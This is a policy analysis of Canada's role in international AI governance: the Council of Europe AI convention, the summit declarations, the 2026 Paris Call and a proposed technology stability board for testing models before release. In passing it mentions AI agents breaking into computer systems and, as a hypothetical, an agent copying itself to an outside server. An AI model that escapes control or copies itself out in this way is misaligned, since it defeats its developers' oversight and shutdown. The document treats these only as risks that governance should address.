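The European Union ratified the convention on 15 May 2026 and was still the only signatory to have done so. The convention needs five ratifications, including three by Council of Europe member states. The Union is not a member state, so the convention needs at least four more ratifications, including three from member states. It would come into force three to four months after the last of these, so even if all four arrived in December 2026, it could not take effect before April 2027. Meyer had expected it to take effect in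 early 2025.

Canada has not ratified the convention, and it is unclear whether the government has begun preparing to, since the work before a treaty reaches the House of Commons happens inside government. The database also lists no Canadian declaration on private companies and no federal reservation. Norway declared when it signed that it would apply the convention's obligations to companies, while Ukraine chose other measures. Canada can wait until it ratifies to decide.

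### Will it change what Canada does?

The argument that it will depends on four premises:

1. The convention will come into force.
2. Canada will ratify it.
3. Its duties go further than Canada's existing law and policy.
4. Canada will carry out those duties.

The convention is likely to enter into force, because fifteen member states have signed it and only three of them need to ratify it. But none ratified it in the first two years, and Hoxtell found that governments' interest had shifted from binding rules towards economic competition and national security.

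Canadian ratification is less certain. Ministers praised the convention when they signed it, and its flexibility makes it easy to join. But the provinces could delay ratification, and the government has changed its leader and priorities since signing. Hoxtell thinks American ratification is highly unlikely under President Trump. That removes one source of pressure on Ottawa and may make some ministers wary of ratifying before Canada's largest trading partner.

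Federal departments already work under the Treasury Board's Directive on Automated Decision-Making, which requires impact assessments, notice and recourse for many automated decisions. The convention would add independent oversight and international reporting, and would make it harder for a later government to drop these protections quietly. It could change much more for companies, because Canada has no general AI law. The European Union could declare that its AI Act would implement the convention's obligations for companies. Canada might have said something similar about its own AI bill if Parliament had passed it.

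Canada would face little outside pressure to carry out its duties under the convention. A party must report on its activities within two years of joining and periodically after that. The conference of the parties can make recommendations, but no court hears complaints and no one can impose a fine. Much of the convention's effect might come before ratification, when officials look for gaps in Canadian law and ministers have to decide how to address companies' AI activities.

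The argument is fairly strong for modest improvements in how federal departments use AI, but weak for private companies, since Canada could ratify the convention and leave companies' obligations much as they are.

### Is the convention too weak?

In March 2024, AlgorithmWatch's *Open Letter to Council of Europe Member States* asked the convention's negotiators to cover the public and private sectors equally and to reject blanket exemptions for security and defence, but they did neither. The Council's Parliamentary Assembly (PACE) welcomed the draft but regretted the unequal treatment of companies. Meyer called "national security interests" an elastic phrase that governments have used to justify tariffs on steel. In Computer Weekly's *UK and others sign first 'binding' treaty on AI and human rights*, lawyers at Bird & Bird warned that the lack of strict enforcement criteria could limit the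 treaty's impact.

Defenders reply that a stricter treaty would have had fewer members. Many European governments shared this view and were willing to accept a looser text, since the AI Act would bind companies in the European Union anyway. All five countries that reportedly threatened to stay out, including Canada, have signed, which supports the defenders' argument. The cybercrime convention also shows that a treaty built on broad principles can attract members for decades.

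But none of those five countries has ratified, so flexibility has so far added signatories without creating duties for any of the countries that asked for it. The European Union gave up coverage of companies by default largely to bring in the United States, which signed but will probably not ratify for now. The concession may still be worthwhile if Canada, Japan and Britain ratify, because parties can strengthen their declarations on companies at any time and can negotiate additions to the text.

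## Summit declarations and the proposed technology stability board

Since 2023 Canada has endorsed a series of non-binding political declarations on AI. In September 2026 Mark Carney and Evan Solomon began to argue for a more lasting institution, a technology stability board that would evaluate AI models before companies release them.

### Bletchley and Seoul

François-Philippe Champagne, then the innovation minister, represented Canada at the first summit, at Bletchley Park in England in November 2023. Canada, 27 other countries including the United States and China, and the European Union endorsed the Bletchley Declaration. They agreed that frontier AI could do serious and even catastrophic harm, and promised to identify the risks together and support international research on them, but did not promise to regulate AI. Britain also commissioned the scientific report that Yoshua Bengio led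 as an independent scientist, not on behalf of the Canadian government.

Trudeau attended the Seoul summit of May 2024 by video. Canada, 26 other countries and the European Union signed a statement on AI risk there, according to Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit*. The signatories planned to set "red lines", meaning levels of risk that a frontier model should not cross, and to develop safety tests that work across borders. To judge a model, they might consider its capabilities, its resistance to attack and how widely people would use it. They left the actual limits to be decided later.

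Cohere made a separate promise in Seoul, where it and 15 other companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Each firm agreed to publish its own limits on risk and hold back any model it could not keep within them. The Canadian government took on no obligation to check whether Cohere complied.

### Preparing for Paris with France

On 26 September 2024 Trudeau and Emmanuel Macron issued a joint declaration in Ottawa, partly to prepare for the next summit. The *Canada – France Declaration on Artificial Intelligence* (Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada, 2024) includes some work that had already begun, such as a call for joint research projects funded by agencies in both countries. The two leaders also expected CAISI, which had not yet opened, to work with France's new centre for AI evaluation. They wanted to bring their countries' AI rules closer together and to promote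 the use of French in creating and distributing AI, an issue much debated in Quebec.

Canada also agreed to co-chair the working group on global AI governance, one of the summit's five themes. Having helped to lead the preparations, it could not easily refuse to sign the result.

### The Paris summit

Trudeau represented Canada at the AI Action Summit, which France and India co-chaired on 10 and 11 February 2025. He signed the leaders' statement, *Inclusive and Sustainable AI for People and the Planet*. Its signatories supported AI that is "open, inclusive, transparent, ethical, safe, secure and trustworthy", and recognised the energy demands of data centres. They favoured more cooperation through the United Nations, the OECD and the network of safety institutes. China and India signed, but the United States and the United Kingdom did not.

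The United States and Britain refused to sign for different reasons. The United States objected to the statement's whole direction, and its vice-president, JD Vance, told the summit that "excessive" regulation would "kill a transformative sector". Britain was asking, at least in public, for a more demanding text. Its government said that the statement had too little practical detail on global governance and did not deal adequately with national security.

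Trudeau argued for guardrails in a speech on 10 February. He said that without rules and transparency the gains from AI might go to a handful of "oligarchs", and that governments had to protect people against misuse, including "cunning disinformation". But he also warned against "heavy-handed" regulation at the cost of innovation, BetaKit reported.

His other business in Paris was mostly about growth, which put him closer to Vance on practical policy than their split over the declaration suggests. He chaired a roundtable on the infrastructure and energy that AI needs, met more than a dozen chief executives and promoted the use of AI by small businesses, according to the Prime Minister of Canada's summary of the trip.

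Canadian technology executives disagreed about the summit. Harley Finkelstein, the president of Shopify, shared Vance's speech with the comment "He nails it. Optimism over fear." Sara Hooker, then a research executive at Cohere, was more guarded. She said that even the European Union was taking care to balance safety with innovation, and that the divisions in Paris ran along national lines.

Signing the AI statement did Canada very little harm. The only possible harm was diplomatic, and the timing was poor because the United States was threatening Canada with tariffs and Trudeau was in Europe partly to strengthen other partnerships. Signing added a small disagreement between the two countries, but the tariff threats came first, and it would be hard to trace any later American measure to the statement.

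The gains from signing were also small. Canada stood with France and the European Union just as it took over the G7 presidency, and it stayed in a process it had helped to run. But signing gave Canada no money, no access to AI models and no say over American companies. Britain refused to sign and still renewed its AI security partnership with Canada in October 2026, so the statement seems to have made little difference to whom Canada could work with.

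### New Delhi

The summit in New Delhi in February 2026 ended with a broad, voluntary declaration that emphasized spreading the benefits of AI more than controlling frontier models. The United States and Britain joined, which was easier because it committed them to so little. It is unclear what Canada sought in New Delhi or whether it made any promise of its own.

### The September statement at the United Nations

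Governments returned to frontier risks later that year, after AI agents had broken into real computer systems. On 21 September, as leaders gathered for the United Nations General Assembly, Carney signed a joint statement with the leaders or foreign ministers of 19 other countries and the president of the European Commission. *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026) lists Germany, Australia, Singapore, Kenya and South Africa among the signatories. *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that another country had joined by the next day.

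The United States, China, Britain and France were not among the first signatories. Le Monde Informatique mentioned France's absence in the headline of its article *Appel à renforcer le contrôle de l'IA*.

The leaders called on companies to adopt safety protocols that include mandatory testing before release, and to give independent evaluators enough access to assess the risks. They wanted governments to coordinate standards and share reports of serious incidents. They also asked United Nations members to "explore creating an international institution" that could set standards, help verify compliance and bring states together when AI crosses a capability threshold, such as the ability to carry out a major cyberattack without human help.

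Carney was endorsing a stricter rule than Canada has at home, where no law makes testing mandatory for frontier models. The request to explore an international institution was more cautious, since a government can explore an idea for years.

President Trump told the General Assembly on 22 September that the United States rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI, according to The Canadian Press' *Canada joins calls for stronger oversight of AI* (2026). Bengio addressed the Security Council the next day.

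### The Paris Call

The Paris Call of 9 November 2026 is the most detailed of these declarations. Macron hosted the meeting at the Élysée Palace, and about 50 people took part, including the chief executives of OpenAI and Anthropic. Companies signed the same text as governments, which they had not done at the earlier summits.

The signatories promised to build a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks. They would focus on cyberattacks, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and models that escape human control. They agreed to publish evaluation results, except sensitive findings, in a standard format and to create a public repository. Much of the technical work could go through the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, the renamed network of safety institutes that CAISI helped to found.

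On accountability, the signatories committed to "strict compliance" with safety standards that national authorities set or recognise. The force of this commitment depends on each country having such standards. Canada has no general AI law, so for now a developer there could meet the commitment with little effort.

Governments and developers also took on separate tasks:

| Governments | Developers |
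|---|---|
| Recognise that the law must make clear who is responsible for large-scale damage, including across borders | Disclose what their models can do, their limitations and their known risks |
| Offer confidential channels for whistleblowers who report systemic risks | Support independent evaluation "where appropriate" |
| | Be able to shut down models under their control, including during training and internal use |
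| | Monitor new capabilities and protect internal researchers who report problems |

Developers also acknowledged the risk that users will remove the safeguards from open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify, but did not say what they would do about it.

The third part of the Call would have companies and governments agree on how to classify incidents and share timely warnings about serious cyber incidents, failures of control and other signs of danger. For example, if a company discovered that one of its agents had copied itself to an outside server, it would shut the agent down where it could and warn the authorities, who could alert other governments and companies before the same thing happened elsewhere. The signatories have not settled who would run such a system. They agreed only to explore "whether a cooperation mechanism would help".

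The published lists of signatories differ. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) listed six governments: Canada, Bahrain, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway. It remained open to new endorsements. A day later, the Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) listed nine, adding Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom.

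Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Mistral AI, Cohere and several smaller developers signed as companies. The Canadian list has ten companies and the Dutch list has nine, because only the Canadian one includes Sakana AI, a Japanese developer. Bengio's non-profit, LawZero, signed as a civil society group.

The texts also differ by one word, "verification", which is among the urgent priorities in the Dutch version and the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) but not in the Canadian version. Ottawa may have posted an earlier draft.

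The United States, China, Google and Meta had not signed by 10 November. But Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, took part in the talks, so the American government was at least willing to listen.

### Does the Paris Call need enforcement?

*AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that CeSIA, a French AI safety group, complained that the Call is too weak. The signatories set no common limit on acceptable risk, and nobody can penalise a company that breaks its commitments. BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) questioned how well the commitments could work without the United States and China.

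Global News' *Canada joins AI safety declaration but without 'teeth,' what can it do?* quoted a Canadian critic's advice to "go talk to the families in Tumbler Ridge" about voluntary standards. A shooter killed several people in Tumbler Ridge, a town in British Columbia, in February 2026. OpenAI had banned the shooter's account months earlier but had not told the police.

Supporters of the Call can reply that a binding text would have taken years, and that the convention is still not in force. Anthropic and OpenAI build the leading models, so their promises matter even if their government makes none. Public promises also give employees and journalists something specific to hold companies to.

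This reply works better for promises to publish a model's known risks than for promises to report incidents. Outsiders can see whether a company has published the risks, but they are much less likely to find out about an incident it has kept to itself, and early warning depends on companies reporting those incidents. The whistleblower protection helps here, but only once governments set up the channels.

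Canada could show that it takes the Call seriously by opening such a channel, publishing CAISI's test results in the shared format and proposing rules on liability for large-scale damage. It can do all three whatever the US government decides.

### What Canada proposes

Carney suggested in mid-September 2026 that a global "technology stability" body, similar to the Financial Stability Board, would make sense. Solomon raised AI safety with other G20 countries on 18 September and discussed a technology stability board with his G7 counterparts on 22 September. He said the board would evaluate AI models before their release, according to The Canadian Press' *Minister says he's working with G7 to set up AI safety organization* (2026).

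Carney chaired the Financial Stability Board, the model for the proposed technology stability board, from 2011 to 2018. The G20 created it in 2009, after the financial crisis, and its members include finance ministries, central banks and regulators from the United States and China. The members agree on common standards, which each country puts into its own rules. The board also publishes a yearly list of the banks whose failure would do the most damage worldwide, and national regulators make those banks hold extra capital.

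Under this design, governments could set up an AI board quickly, without waiting for a treaty, and countries that reject binding international rules might still join.

The Financial Stability Board works because its members can already regulate banks. Most countries, including Canada, have no comparable regulator for frontier AI. If Canada's representative agreed to a standard at the proposed technology stability board, the federal government would not yet have the power to apply it to a developer.

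The Financial Stability Board also doesn't examine individual banks or approve their products. A board that evaluated models before release would need secure access to them, expert testers and a rule for what happens when a model fails. The comparison is therefore loose:

| | GPAI | Financial Stability Board | Proposed technology stability board |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main work | Expert reports and projects | Common financial standards and peer review | Evaluation of AI models before release |
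| Members | 46 countries and the European Union | Financial authorities, mainly from G20 countries | Undecided; Canada has raised it with the G7 |
| Who carries out its conclusions | Governments, if they choose | National regulators | Unclear |
| Power to stop a release | None | None | Unclear |

Suppose a Californian company is about to release a model that can break into hospital networks on its own. An advisory body such as GPAI could publish a report on this kind of risk, perhaps months later. A board with access to the model could find the problem before release and warn its members, who could then press the company and the American government to act. The board would need legal authority over the company to stop the release, and that would require American consent through a treaty or a US law.

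Solomon and Carney have not made clear how much power they want the board to have. On 23 September, Solomon spoke of working with partners to set up "regulation on AI safety and reliability", which suggests authority over companies. Carney's comparison suggests a weaker body that relies on persuasion. A board that could only test and warn would still be useful, and more useful than GPAI, whose experts had no right to examine companies' models.

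When reporters asked Solomon whether Canada was leading the international effort, he pointed to domestic legislation, including the proposed rules on chatbots. He claimed a "very leading" role only for Canada's investment in Bengio's work, according to The Canadian Press' *AI minister says Canada working 'alongside' partners on AI safety* (2026).

### How others have responded

No other government appears to have publicly adopted Canada's plan, although several leaders want something similar. In the September statement, 20 countries had already supported exploring an international institution. António Guterres, the United Nations secretary-general, went further at an AI safety summit in Barbados on 23 November, asking member states to agree by the following year on a framework with independent oversight, according to The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks*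 (2026). A United Nations body would include many countries that a board built around the G7 might leave out, but it would probably take longer to negotiate.

Britain may offer a more practical route. It wants to take international AI standards to the G20 in 2027, according to Libnanews' *Sécurité internationale de l'IA* (2026). The Financial Stability Board reports to the G20, whose members include the United States and China, so Canada could propose an AI counterpart to the board there.

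Andrew Bailey, the governor of the Bank of England and now chair of the Financial Stability Board, also supports testing AI models before release. In a letter to the G20 in August, he called cyber risk the "most immediate concern" that frontier AI posed to the financial system (Yildirim, 2026, *Bank of England Governor Warns AI Represents Threat to the Global Economy*). A month later he urged governments to test frontier models more before their public launch (Lyon, 2026, *Bailey calls for greater AI testing as risks to economy rise*). Such testing would be the proposed technology stability board's main task, but his call for it was not an endorsement of the board itself.

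The American position is the largest obstacle. Trump's speech left little room for an international regulator, and his September agreement with AI executives relied mainly on self-regulation. A board without the United States could still test models that companies volunteered, but it could put pressure on an American developer that refused only if members were willing to restrict sales in their own markets.

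Karadeglija reported that Solomon appealed for quick action at a cybersecurity conference in Ottawa on 3 December. A small board with voluntary testing would be quicker to set up, because governments could start one without new laws. If Canada wants a board that can stop a release, it will have to persuade the United States first.
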